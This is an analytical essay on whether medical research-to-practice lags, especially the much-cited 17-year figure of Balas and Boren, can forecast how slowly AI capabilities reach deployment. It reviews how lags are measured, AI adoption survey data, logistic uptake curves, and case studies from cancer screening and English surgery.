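# Do Medical Translation Lags Predict How Slowly AI Capabilities Reach Deployment?

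## The question, and what counts as a delay

Medical researchers use "translation lag" to mean the time between a research finding and its use in ordinary care. The most quoted estimate is 17 years. Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to spread about as slowly. AI has a similar gap between when a system first performs a task in a laboratory, such as reading a scan or checking a contract, and when it does that task every day in hospitals or law offices, if it ever does. How long will that gap be, and does the record of medicine help to estimate it in advance?

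Forecasters are drawn to medicine as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out, because medical innovations have decades of dated records and because medical mistakes can kill. Medicine is also a regulated sector, where a public authority must approve the product, the provider or the act before it is lawful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite US regulation of medical devices among the rules that hold AI back in high-stakes work.

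### From invention to widespread use

Narayanan and Kapoor split the path into four parts. Invention is the development of a new method, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Innovation is the development of a product that uses the method. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use the product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. Regulated goods also need authorisation. A chatbot that drafts emails doesn't need it, but a program that finds tumours on chest X-rays does, so the X-ray program has five steps to complete: researchers show that the method works, a company builds something a hospital can install, a regulator permits its sale, one hospital uses it on ordinary patients, and eventually most hospitals do.

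Forecasts of AI often go wrong because people use the same words for different events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products or workflows, and when it begins to have measurable effects on such things as productivity and jobs. Their example is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A computer scientist who expects it by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The date when a capability first exists is the hardest for an outsider to establish, since it probably appears first inside the company that built it, and tests can confirm narrow skills more easily than broad ones.

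Medicine has more steps and better records of them. A clinical trial tests a treatment on people under a fixed plan, usually by comparing patients who receive it with patients who do not. A treatment's landmark trial is the first study the profession accepts as proof that it works. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, decides whether a company may sell the product. A guideline is a professional or public body's published recommendation about which patients should receive which treatment. A payer, meaning an insurer or a public health service, decides whether to cover the cost.

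In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) tried to divide this path into datable events. They began with nearly 200 candidates and kept 11, among them the recruitment of the first patient, the main publication, the regulator's approval, the first routine use, the first guideline, the decision to pay for the treatment and the point when it becomes standard practice. They could give no general rule for that last event, saying only that it "will vary by intervention". This is awkward because most people who complain of a delay are thinking of the time until a treatment becomes standard practice.

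### Two dates make a delay

Measuring a delay requires choosing two dated events, a start marker and an end marker. In their history of British smoking policy, Hanney and colleagues show how much this choice matters. The ban on television advertising came 26 years after the first evidence linking smoking with ill health, and a widespread advertising ban came 54 years after it. The delay from the first evidence on passive smoking to widespread bans was 39 years.

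Their case study of olanzapine, a drug for schizophrenia, has a similar ambiguity at the other end. They count 20 years from discovery, the point at which researchers had a definite drug to test, to use across the British health service. Counting from the earlier laboratory work gives 28 years. The end marker was a recommendation from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England. NICE was founded only in 1999, so some of the apparent wait reflects the institution's age and has little to do with doctors or evidence.

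Stages can also overlap. In British research on screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, a community study began in 1984 and reported in 1991, but the first full-scale randomised trial started in 1989. Hanney and colleagues count the earlier stage as five years because the next had begun by then. Counting until publication would give seven.

Some of the time is also well spent. Screening for aneurysms leads some men to have serious surgery for swellings that would never have burst, so it made sense to wait for a large trial. For this reason Hanney and colleagues recommend calling the whole period "time elapsed" and keeping "lag" for the part that better policy could remove. Most published figures for "lags" are actually figures for time elapsed.

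With AI, the start marker can also shift because the product itself may change. Nilsen, Hald and Neher (2026), in *When is AI "just another innovation"?*, point out that an image-reading program whose internal settings stay fixed after installation behaves much like a conventional medical product. Generative systems, which produce text or images on request, are less stable because vendors update them and similar requests can bring different answers. A hospital may therefore be using a version in its third year that nobody tested in the first, so choosing which version's trial marks the start of the delay is a matter of judgement.

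### Who uses it, and how much

The end marker is usually some level of uptake, the share of eligible people, clinicians or organisations that use an innovation. These shares can differ widely. Suppose that 60 out of 100 equal-sized hospitals buy a diagnostic program, that a quarter of the doctors in those 60 use it, and that they use it for a third of the patients it could help. Uptake is then 60 percent by hospital, 15 percent by doctor and 5 percent by patient. Medical studies often use the half-use point, the date when uptake reaches 50 percent, as their end marker. The program has passed that point if one counts hospitals, but is far from it if one counts doctors or patients.

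Real figures for AI use in American workplaces vary just as widely. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three surveys from the end of 2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, adds a version of the Bureau's own survey that weights firms by number of employees.

| What the figure counts (United States, November 2025 to January 2026) | Share | Source |
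|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% | Allen |
| The same, weighting firms by employees | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job at all | 41% | Allen |
| Workers who used it for their job at least once in the past week | 35% | Allen |
| Workers who used it for their job daily in the past week | 12% | Allen |
| Labour force at firms that have adopted AI, according to executives | 78% | Allen |

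Allen attributes the gap between 18 and 78 percent mainly to whether a survey counts firms or workers. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but employ only about 27 percent of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up under 1 percent and employ 56 percent. Large firms are also more likely to adopt AI, so a plain count of firms, which mostly reflects small businesses, gives a lower figure. This can hardly be the whole explanation, since weighting the Census survey by employment closes only 14 of the 60 points. Allen also suggests that firms answering the Census Bureau may take the question to mean substantial use, and that the senior executives who answer the survey behind the 78 percent may feel pressure to report AI as an efficiency measure.

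The wording of a survey question also affects measured adoption. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, and the last reading under that question was 10 percent, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026). In November the Bureau began asking about any business function, and by the end of the year the figure was 18 percent. Reported use in manufacturing rose by 159 percent between the old series and the new. A real surge of that size would probably have continued for a while, but overall use stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December to May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier gap, in which 35 to 40 percent of workers reported using AI at work while the main firm survey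 found that 5 to 7 percent of businesses did. They also attribute most of the gap to measurement.

People who have access to a tool may seldom use it. Allen regards the 78 percent figure as a good upper bound on access to AI at work. Fewer people use it at all, and fewer still use it regularly. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that 63.5 percent of survey respondents had used generative AI at some time, 51.8 percent had used it for work, and 37.4 percent had used it in the past week. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

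Use can also deepen while the number of adopters stays the same. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, the workplace version of OpenAI's chatbot. They measured weekly active users per employee, messages, and tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces. Total tokens grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already adopted by June 2025, they grew nearly fourfold, which a count of adopting firms would miss. The data come from OpenAI and cover only its customers, so they are weak evidence about firms in general. Tokens are also a rough measure of work done, since a newer model may write more in reply to the same request. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that use within firms remains narrow, with 57 percent of adopters using AI in three business functions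 or fewer.

### The logistic curve

Uptake seldom climbs in a straight line. A few users come first, then many within a short time, then the stragglers. Economists commonly describe this S-shape with the logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(t − t50)))

Here p(t) is uptake at time t, as a share between 0 and 1. The date t50 is the half-use point, exp is the exponential function, and r is the growth rate per year, which sets the curve's steepness. When t equals t50, the exponent is zero and exp(0) is 1, so p is one half.

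The rate r is easier to understand through the odds, the ratio of users to non-users. Rearranging the formula gives p/(1 − p) = exp(r(t − t50)), so the odds are multiplied by exp(r) each year. Going from 10 to 50 percent uptake raises the odds from 1/9 to 1, which takes ln 9 / r years, or about 2.2 / r, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is about 10 years if r is 0.22 a year, which raises the odds by about a quarter annually, and about 2 years if r is 1.1, which triples them annually.

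The curve never touches zero, so measuring a delay requires choosing a starting level. On the slower curve, starting at 1 percent instead of 10 percent would turn 10 years into 21. The 10 percent convention goes back at least to *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), which fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid seed across American states and farming districts. Stokey (2018) notes that Griliches dated an area's entry at 10 percent. Griliches summarised each area by its origin, slope and ceiling (the level at which uptake finally settles). Griliches (1960) reported that doctors' use of new drugs followed a similar pattern.

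The formula above sets the ceiling at 100 percent, but many products never come near that. If uptake levels off at 60 percent, the climb from 10 to 50 percent with r at 0.22 takes nearly 15 years instead of 10. If it levels off at 40 percent, use never reaches 50 percent, and a study that includes only innovations that reached that point will omit such cases. The rate r also doesn't cover the years before the first tenth of users adopt a product. For example, a drug might go from 10 to 50 percent in two years after fifteen years of trials.

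Fitting the curve to AI has so far produced very different speeds. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) obtains a rate of 0.25 a year from a survey of AI use in companies between 2017 and 2025, and 0.13 from AI's share of American job advertisements. It assumes 0.85 for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. By the ln 9 rule, these rates imply about 9, 17 and 2.6 years to go from a tenth to a half of the ceiling. The company figure comes from nine annual observations that follow an S-curve only loosely, and job advertisements count vacancies, which may change for reasons unrelated to how many people use AI.

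## How the 17-year figure was calculated

The 17-year figure comes mainly from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000), a six-page article in a yearbook of medical computing. Balas and Boren argued for computer systems that would show doctors trial results as they made decisions. One example they gave was eye care for people with diabetes. A trial linked early treatment to better outcomes in 1981, and the American Diabetes Association issued guidelines in 1988, but in the late 1990s only 38 percent of patients were having the yearly eye examination. To estimate such delays more generally, Balas and Boren added together the durations of separate stages. They took most of these from other researchers' measurements and calculated the last one themselves.

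### Adding up the stages

A finding has to pass through a journal, a searchable database of articles, and then a review, guideline or textbook before it reaches most doctors. *Closing the chasm between research and practice* (Green, 2014) lists Balas and Boren's estimates of how long each stage takes and what share of research is lost there. The last column below shows the surviving shares multiplied together.

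| Stage | Time | Research lost | Research left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished study to submission | not counted | 18% | 82% |
| Submission to acceptance by a journal | 6 months | 46% | 44% |
| Acceptance to publication | 6 months | almost none | 44% |
| Publication to listing in a database | 3 months | 35% | 29% |
| Database to reviews, guidelines and textbooks | 6 to 13 years | 50% | 14% |
| Reviews and textbooks to use in practice | 9.3 years | none | 14% |

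With 6 years for the review stage, the times add up to about 16.6 years, which rounds to 17. The final 9.3 years, more than half of the total, is the part that Balas and Boren calculated. For each of nine medical procedures, they found the landmark trial and a published rate of use, then divided the rate by the number of years between the trial and the published rate. The last two columns of the next table show this calculation for each row.

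| Procedure | Landmark trial | Use (year of the source) | Points gained per year | Years to 50% use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% (1997) | 1.9 | 26 |
| Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attack | 1971 | 20% (1989) | 1.1 | 45 |
| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 35.6% (1997) | 1.8 | 28 |
| Diabetic eye examination | 1981 | 38.4% (1997) | 2.4 | 21 |
| Beta blockers after heart attack | 1982 | 61.9% (1997) | 4.1 | 12 |
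| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% (1997) | 4.7 | 11 |
| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% (1995) | 5.9 | 8 |
| Stool test for bowel cancer | 1986 | 17% (1992) | 2.8 | 18 |
| Diabetic foot care | 1993 | 20% (1998) | 4.0 | 13 |

The nine yearly gains average 3.2 percentage points. The rest is two lines of arithmetic:

50 / 3.2 = 15.6 years from the trial's publication to 50 percent use

15.6 − 6.3 = 9.3 years from reviews and textbooks to 50 percent use

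The 6.3 years is Balas and Boren's estimate of the shortest time evidence needed to get from publication into reviews and textbooks. They took it from a 1982 study of four indexing services and a 1992 comparison of expert advice on heart attacks with the trial evidence. It doesn't affect the total, because they subtracted it to get the 9.3 years and then added it back when they summed the stages. The 17 years is therefore the 15.6 years from the nine procedures plus about a year in which journals handle the manuscript.

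The best-known correction to the figure also has a problem, because the 9.3 years for the last stage is a remainder and was not measured separately. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) pointed out that the review stage ranged from 6 to 13 years and that Balas and Boren had used the low end. Morris et al. allowed for the whole range and put the total at 17 to 23 years. But a review stage of 13 years would shorten the last stage by seven years and leave the total at about 17.

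### Zero use and a straight line

Balas and Boren assumed that nobody used a procedure when its landmark trial was published. This can't be true of flu vaccine, which American doctors had been giving for two decades by 1968, the year of its landmark trial. The mammography paper, published in 1982, reported ten to fourteen years of follow-up from a screening trial, so both the evidence and some of the screening were older than the paper.

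They also assumed that use rises by the same number of points every year, whereas uptake usually follows something closer to the S-curve described earlier. Only four of the nine procedures had passed 50 percent, so the half-use point for the other five is a projection. The stool test had reached 17 percent after six years, and a straight line through that point reaches 50 percent in nearly 18 years. A logistic curve through the same point, starting from 1 percent at publication and levelling off at 100, reaches 50 percent in about 9. For mammography, which was already at 70 percent, the logistic curve puts the half-use point at about 13 years instead of 11.

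Averaging the nine yearly gains and then converting the result to years gives 15.6 years, but converting each procedure's gain to years before averaging gives 20, because slow procedures count for more in an average of years. Balas and Boren date the foot care trial to 1993 in their table, but the paper in their reference list is from 1989. Using 1989 lowers the average gain to 3.0 points a year and raises the 15.6-year figure to 16.7.

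Balas and Boren asked whether 50 percent was an acceptable threshold for success but left the question open. A higher threshold would have given a longer delay.

All these changes move the answer by only a few years, whereas the procedures themselves range from 8 years for cholesterol screening to 45 for clot-dissolving drugs. The choice of procedures is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply the number elsewhere. Seven of the nine are vaccinations, screening tests or routine check-ups, which depend on people coming in when they may feel well. The rates of use are also American. A forecaster who applies the 17-year figure to AI is therefore relying mostly on the history of American preventive care between the late 1960s and the late 1990s.

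### The 14 percent claim

The 17-year figure often appears in the claim that it takes that long to turn 14 percent of original research into benefits for patients. Green (2008), in *Making research relevant*, traces both numbers to Balas. The 14 percent is the product of the fractions of research that survive each stage: 0.82 × 0.54 × 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.144.

This product counts research reports rather than treatments, so a report can be lost without harming any patient. Green notes that journals rejected the 46 percent largely because of problems with sample size and design, and accepts that this protected the quality of what they published. Patients probably lose little when a reviewer leaves out a weak trial of a drug that three stronger trials have already tested. Green is more worried about the 18 percent that researchers never submit, usually because they expect editors to reject negative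 results. Doctors could use those results, which often show which patients a treatment doesn't suit. The 35 percent loss came mainly from inconsistent indexing, and Green expects better databases to have reduced it since the mid-1990s.

The last row of the stage table shows no loss between textbooks and practice, which Green takes to mean that doctors eventually apply all of the recommended practices. Yet the nine procedures Balas and Boren used to calculate the length of that stage had rates of use between 17 and 70 percent. The popular sentence therefore combines two different endpoints, because the 14 percent figure is based on eventual full use of every surviving recommendation, while the 17-year figure covers only the time until half-use.

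A direct count of successes from an earlier starting point gives a lower share. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* followed 101 discoveries published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983 with clear claims of medical promise. By 2003, five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors used only one of those extensively. A discovery that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely ever to do so. When an author of the original paper had ties to industry, human testing came about eight times as fast, with a margin of error of 3 to 19 times.

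### Other routes to 17

Other researchers also arrived at 17 years, which gives the figure some of its authority, but they were timing different things. Grant and colleagues, whose work Morris and colleagues describe, studied five advances in the care of newborn babies. They started with recent papers on each advance and followed the references back through four generations of publications. The four generations spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant, a substance that helps premature babies' lungs to open, 21 years for intravenous feeding, and 17 for each of the other three. These periods start and end with publications, so they don't measure how many babies received the treatments. Wratschko's 17 years is the upper limit of a range for the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, so the match depends on using the top of that range.

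Economists needed to estimate the delay between research and health gains to calculate the return on public spending on medical research. Morris and colleagues report that the health gains from British heart disease research give a return of 9 percent a year if the delay is 17 years, 13 percent if it is 10 years, and 6 percent if it is 25 years. The same method has since produced estimates of 15 years for cancer, in *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research*, and 16 years for diseases of the joints, bones and muscles, in *Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research*.

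The researchers started with the papers cited in clinical guidelines. In the cancer study, 22 guidelines cited 4,407 papers, whose average age was 8 years. In the musculoskeletal study, the average was 9 years. The researchers then added about 7 years to each average, 3 for the time from the award of a grant to publication and 4 for the time from a guideline's recommendation to better health. Both studies took the 7 years from earlier work, so nearly half of each total is the same estimate. A few very old papers also raise the averages. Half of the cancer papers were 6 years old or less, and the oldest was 88.

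Morris and colleagues wondered whether the repeated 17 was a coincidence. One explanation they offer is that long delays are hard to measure, because citation indexes go back only so far and people forget, which limits how high estimates can go and brings the averages closer together. *17 years from research to impact*, by Phipps, summarises how long research took to affect the world outside academia in 264 case studies that Hong Kong universities submitted in 2020. The average was 14 years for health research, with 11 for Chinese medicine and 19 for clinical dentistry. Planning and surveying took 7 years, and philosophy 16.5. These data have a more explicit limit, because the rules allowed only effects within a set period. Universities also chose their best cases, so neither very slow research nor research that never had any effect could appear.

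### What 23 studies measured

Morris and colleagues wanted to combine the published estimates but could not, because almost no two of them measured the same thing. They collected 23 papers that quantified a delay in health research. Some measured the time from ethical approval to publication, some from publication to a guideline, and others from the synthesis of a chemical to its approval as a drug. Only one, by Balas and Boren, measured the time until research was used in practice. The literature had little on the early years between discovery and development, or on the years between publication and use, which matter most to patients.

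The averages also concealed wide variation. One review found that trials with negative results took just over a year longer to publish than trials with positive ones. But negative trials ranged from six to eight years and positive trials from four to five, so the slowest negative trial could take four years longer than the fastest positive one. Doctors also sometimes adopted treatments before there was evidence for them. Experts took at least six years to recommend clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks after trials had supported them, but doctors gave heart attack patients lidocaine as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. Lidocaine had no landmark trial from which to measure a delay, and any such trial would have come after doctors were already using the drug.

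The most informative estimate for the early years comes from Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008), whom the surgeon David Gorski quotes at length on the website Science-Based Medicine. They took treatments for which at least one study, published between 1990 and 2004 and cited more than 1,000 times, had claimed a benefit. They then looked for the first paper or patent describing how to make or isolate each substance. The median time from that first description to the highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 14 to 44 years. When they counted from the first description of any substance in the same class, the median was 27 years.

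Treatments whose benefits later studies contradicted or shrank took a median of 44 years to reach their much-cited study, compared with 17 for those whose benefits held up. (This 17 is another coincidence, since it measures the time between a different pair of markers.) The researchers explain that substances such as vitamin E and oestrogen had been available for decades before anyone claimed that they prolonged life by implausible amounts. For much of the 44 years, nobody was trying to bring the treatment to patients for that purpose, so it would be odd to call that time a delay. The sample is also biased, since it contains only substances that became famous. The end marker is a much-cited study, which may come years before or after ordinary use.

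### Seven British case histories

Morris and colleagues concluded that researchers needed to agree on stages and measures before anyone could shorten the delays. To address this, Hanney and colleagues tested the 11 datable events described earlier on seven British case histories, three in heart and circulatory disease and four in mental health. Each delay runs from discovery to the start of a concerted national roll-out in the United Kingdom. The two smoking rows below belong to one case, as do the two end markers for the advertising ban.

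| Case | Discovery to first human research | Human research to first review of the evidence | Review to first policy statement | Policy to national roll-out | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine (blood pressure drug) | 3 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Olanzapine (schizophrenia drug) | 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Screening for aortic aneurysm | 0 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 26 |
| Smoking: passive smoking to widespread bans | 14 | 5 | 19 | 1 | 39 |
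| Smoking: first evidence to advertising ban (television / widespread) | 12 | 6 | 8 / 30 | 0 / 6 | 26 / 54 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 15 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 49 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for schizophrenia | 17 | 23 | 0 | 8 | 48 |
| Early intervention services for schizophrenia | 6 | after roll-out | 7 (from human research) | 5 | 18 |

All the totals are above 17 years, as Hanney and colleagues expected. They followed single interventions from beginning to end, while the guideline studies averaged the ages of many papers, some of them recent. Their end marker is earlier than the one Balas and Boren used. A zero in the roll-out column means the health service began to act as soon as it had a policy, but patients may have waited years longer.

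The case histories also show why adding up stages is risky. Hanney and colleagues drew each history as parallel tracks for laboratory research, human studies, reviews, guidelines and clinical practice. As with the aneurysm studies, the work on olanzapine overlapped. Laboratory research continued after several human studies, and the paper on the mid-stage trial came out after the large final trials had begun. If one study times the laboratory work and another times the trials, adding their figures counts the overlap twice. The stages in the table do add up to the totals, since each one ends where the next begins. For early intervention, which offers specialist care soon after a first episode of psychosis, the stages did not follow the usual order, and the policy came before anyone had published a review.

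Cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on patterns of thought and behaviour, has the longest waits between policy and roll-out. The evidence and policy were in place, but the health service did not have enough trained therapists. The government later paid to train more through the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme. The two drugs had no such delay, because a doctor can prescribe a new pill in the same appointment as an old one, whereas a course of therapy takes hours of a specialist's time for each patient. For AI, this suggests asking what a system requires of the people around it, since a similar shortage could delay deployment if the system needs new specialists to run it.

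Drugs also had companies to promote them. By the time the final trials of olanzapine succeeded, its manufacturer wanted a fast launch, and it carried out a worldwide plan for approval. Amlodipine benefited from a large trial, which its organisers stopped early because more patients were dying in the comparison group. The researchers published quickly, and the guideline body NICE brought forward its revision, after which amlodipine moved from a third-choice treatment to a first choice. Hanney and colleagues doubt that NICE could bring forward revisions for every treatment without more money. They suggest that much of the delay comes from treatments queueing for limited resources, and that a treatment that looks neglected in hindsight may have had no obvious claim to priority at the time.

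They found delays that seemed avoidable, mostly in the discovery years of amlodipine and of both uses of the therapy. But they were careful not to generalise from seven cases, and some of their dates are estimates.

### The figure after 25 years

Policymakers took up the number almost at once. The National Academies' *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), a widely read report on American health care, cites Balas and Boren for a lag of about 15 to 20 years and calls it unnecessarily long, although Balas and Boren had estimated the time elapsed without working out how much of it was avoidable. The review by Morris and colleagues seems to have spread the number further, even though they expressed doubts about it. According to *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, the idea of a 17-year average gained considerable traction after the review came out.

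Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, examined how researchers now use the figure. Other publications had cited Balas and Boren's article 2,237 times by April 2025. Thomson and colleagues read the 135 English-language articles from 2024 and early 2025 that cited it. They found that 77 quoted the 17-year figure and another 28 used the article as evidence that putting research into practice takes too long, which together make up 78 percent of the articles they read.

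They object to these citations because Balas and Boren's article is more qualified than the slogan and says the delay depends on the field and the benchmark. They are right, but the figure has a more serious problem. Thomson and colleagues treat the 17 years as the average of earlier studies and the 15.6 years as a separate analysis. But the 17-year figure includes 9.3 years taken from the 15.6-year analysis, so the two are nearly the same estimate, and their agreement is not evidence for either.

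Thomson and colleagues also consider the figure out of date. In 2000 there were no iPhones, no social media as we now know it, and few specialists in getting research into use. These changes might well have shortened the delay, but the researchers offer no new measurement, and changes since 2000 could also have lengthened it. Later researchers have measured the delay again for cancer prevention and surgery, and drug approval times are recorded separately.

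Their most useful point is that nobody has established how long implementation ought to take, so it is hard to know whether 17 years is too long. Quick adoption makes sense when the risk is low, the evidence is strong and the organisation is ready. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some doctors quickly adopted the drug ivermectin, which was a mistake. The point about speed agrees with the distinction that Hanney and colleagues draw between time elapsed and avoidable delay, and it applies to AI in hospitals with little change. The authors' remaining argument, that the slogan hides how complicated the work is, concerns how their field presents itself and does not affect how long anything takes.

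The raw observations in Balas and Boren's table are less open to this criticism than the average, because they don't depend on fitting a straight line or assuming that use started at zero. Use of cholesterol screening had passed 50% within 11 years of its landmark trial, beta blockers and mammography within 15, and flu vaccination within 29. Diabetic eye examinations, clot-dissolving drugs and pneumococcal vaccination were still below 50% after 16 to 20 years.

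## Cancer screening and surgery: how evidence affects uptake

Balas and Boren timed nine procedures, each backed by a landmark trial, and found delays of 8 to 45 years. The delays may have differed because some trials were more convincing than others. If doctors and patients respond to proof, practices with stronger evidence should spread faster, and a forecaster could estimate a delay from the quality of the studies. Researchers have since followed five cancer-prevention practices and six surgical trials closely enough to check this. A gallbladder operation that spread quickly through American hospitals around 1990 is a useful comparison because surgeons adopted it before anyone had properly tested it.

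### Five cancer-prevention practices

In *Revisiting time to translation*, Khan, Chambers and Neta (2021) repeated Balas and Boren's analysis for cancer. For each practice, they took the earliest trial supporting the guidelines as the landmark study and checked their choice with specialists at the US National Cancer Institute and the Food and Drug Administration. They then looked for the year in which recorded use passed 50 percent. Two of the practices concern human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. One is co-testing, which means testing for the virus alongside the usual smear test.

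| Practice | Landmark study | First guideline | Half-use point | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 1971 | 1980 | 1992 | 21 |
| Colorectal cancer screening | 1993 | 1996 | 2008 | 15 |
| HPV co-testing | 1999 | 2004 | 2013 | 14 |
| HPV vaccination | 2002 | 2006 | 2016 | 14 |
| Doctors' advice to quit smoking | 1979 | 1996 | 1992 | 13 |

There was hardly any improvement on Balas and Boren's 17 years, although Khan and colleagues describe their average of 15 years as a marginal one. Khan and colleagues start counting at publication, and the comparable part of Balas and Boren's figure is 15.6 years. The five delays in the table average 15.4 years.

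The strength of the evidence doesn't explain why some practices took longer than others to be taken up. Mammography took the longest, even though a randomised trial found that screening cut deaths from breast cancer by 30 percent. HPV co-testing had only a case-control study, which compares people who developed a condition with similar people who did not. Co-testing and the HPV vaccine, which had a randomised trial, both took 14 years.

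The differences among the four faster practices are probably smaller than the errors in their dates. Nobody collected national figures on advice to quit smoking until 1992, when 51 percent of smokers who had seen a doctor in the past year reported receiving it, so the true delay may be well under 13 years. The date for co-testing comes from studies in Minnesota and Maryland. In a 2015 national survey, 81 percent of women had had a recent smear test and a third of those reported a co-test, or about 27 percent of all the women. The survey included women in their twenties, for whom guidelines don't recommend co-testing, and many women didn't know which tests they had had, but co-testing may still not have reached 50 percent use nationally. HPV vaccination passed 50 percent in the year that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cut the recommended course from three doses to two, which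 may have helped.

The mammography row differs from Balas and Boren's result only because the two studies start counting from different years. Balas and Boren started from a 1982 paper and got 11 years, while Khan and colleagues started from the 1971 trial and got 21. Both put 50% use at about 1992 or 1993.

Guidelines did not determine the speed of uptake either. Doctors were already advising most smokers to quit four years before the first American guideline told them to. More trials had appeared during the 1980s, and Khan and colleagues infer that the evidence reached doctors through other channels. Advice also needs no equipment or product approval, so doctors who had heard of the trials could start immediately. The colorectal screening guideline came three years after the landmark trial, but half-use took another twelve. Khan and colleagues attribute the wait to insurance coverage, shortages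 of tests and staff, and patients' confusion over the different schedules. Non-Hispanic white Americans reached half-use in 2005, 12 years after the trial, Black Americans in 2008, after 15 years, and Hispanic Americans in 2018, after 25 years.

The colorectal figure also counts people who had any of three tests, but the landmark trial covered only the stool test. The official task force had added colonoscopy largely by extrapolating from studies of a shorter examination of the bowel. Some of the progress toward half-use therefore came from a test with weaker evidence than the stool test, whose trial marks the start of the measured lag.

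Khan and colleagues wanted to include cancer treatments but could not, because data were scarce and new evidence changed the guidelines before anyone could track uptake. They also left out lung cancer screening, which had a recent guideline and under 5 percent uptake. Their sample therefore includes only practices that stayed much the same for over a decade and eventually succeeded. It omits failures and treatments that spread or vanished within a few years. Applying the same rules to AI would exclude most systems, since few stay the same for 13 years.

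### Six English surgical trials

Starting from a sample of trials avoids part of this problem, because researchers choose the trials before knowing whether anyone acted on them. In *Surgical implementation gap*, Schmidtke, Evison and colleagues (2022) reviewed 655 reports that England's public programme for testing health technology published between 2006 and 2015. They selected surgical trials with a clear, usable result and followed six of them in hospital records from 2001 to 2020. They then showed graphs of the hospital data to 25 people, including trial authors, surgeons and general practitioners, and asked what had caused the changes.

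In three of the six, practice changed as the findings implied. The slowest change concerned stroke patients who cannot swallow. Staff can feed them through a tube down the nose or one through the wall of the abdomen. Results in 2005 favoured the nose tube, but use of abdominal tubes began to fall only in 2013. (The paper's summary rounds these eight years up to a decade.) The earlier trial that supported abdominal tubes had just 30 patients and the new one had 321, so the better evidence was not hard to recognise. Nurses were reluctant to use nose tubes because patients pulled them out, and many nurses regarded any restraint as unethical. A 2007 study that supported some restraints gave them more confidence, and new stroke guidelines followed in 2008.

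In knee replacement, the change came before the trial's results. The trial supported resurfacing the kneecap during the operation, mainly because it saved money later. Patients did about equally well either way. Hospital records show a steep rise in resurfacing from 2015, but the health service had begun paying hospitals extra for operations coded as resurfacing in 2013/14. The separate national joint registry shows only a slow climb, from 33 percent in 2007 to 39 percent in 2019. The payment seems to have changed what hospitals recorded much more than what surgeons did. A rise of six percentage points in twelve years is also a weak example of trial evidence reaching practice.

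The third change followed the evidence most closely. Surgeons can repair a swollen abdominal artery through a large incision or by passing a lining up through the blood vessels, which is called endovascular repair. Results in 2004 showed fewer deaths within 30 days after endovascular repair, and its use rose rapidly. A follow-up published in 2010 found no difference in deaths after eight years, and one published in 2016 found more deaths in the endovascular group beyond eight years. Use began to decline in 2016. Schmidtke and colleagues also credit the 2010 paper with an earlier slowdown, but their analysis dates that slowdown to 2008, so something else must have started it. The reversal in 2016 is better evidence that surgeons were paying attention to trials.

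In the remaining three trials, practice did not change as the findings implied, mostly for defensible reasons. Two large trials found that surgery for acid reflux gave better results than drugs, yet operations declined from 2008. Patients reach a surgeon through their general practitioner, and general practitioners thought that the drugs worked well enough and that hospitals could not handle many more referrals. One called the drugs "cheap as chips". Funders were also unconvinced by the calculation that surgery would save money in the long run.

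The other two trials concerned varicose veins. One found that surgery beat conservative treatment, and the other found that sealing the vein with a laser beat both surgery and foam injections. Neither tested a rival method that uses radiofrequency heat, which became the most common treatment. A Danish trial had favoured that method in 2011, and its manufacturers marketed it heavily. Traditional surgery fell from about 95 percent of procedures to 10 percent over the period, so vein surgeons were not resisting change.

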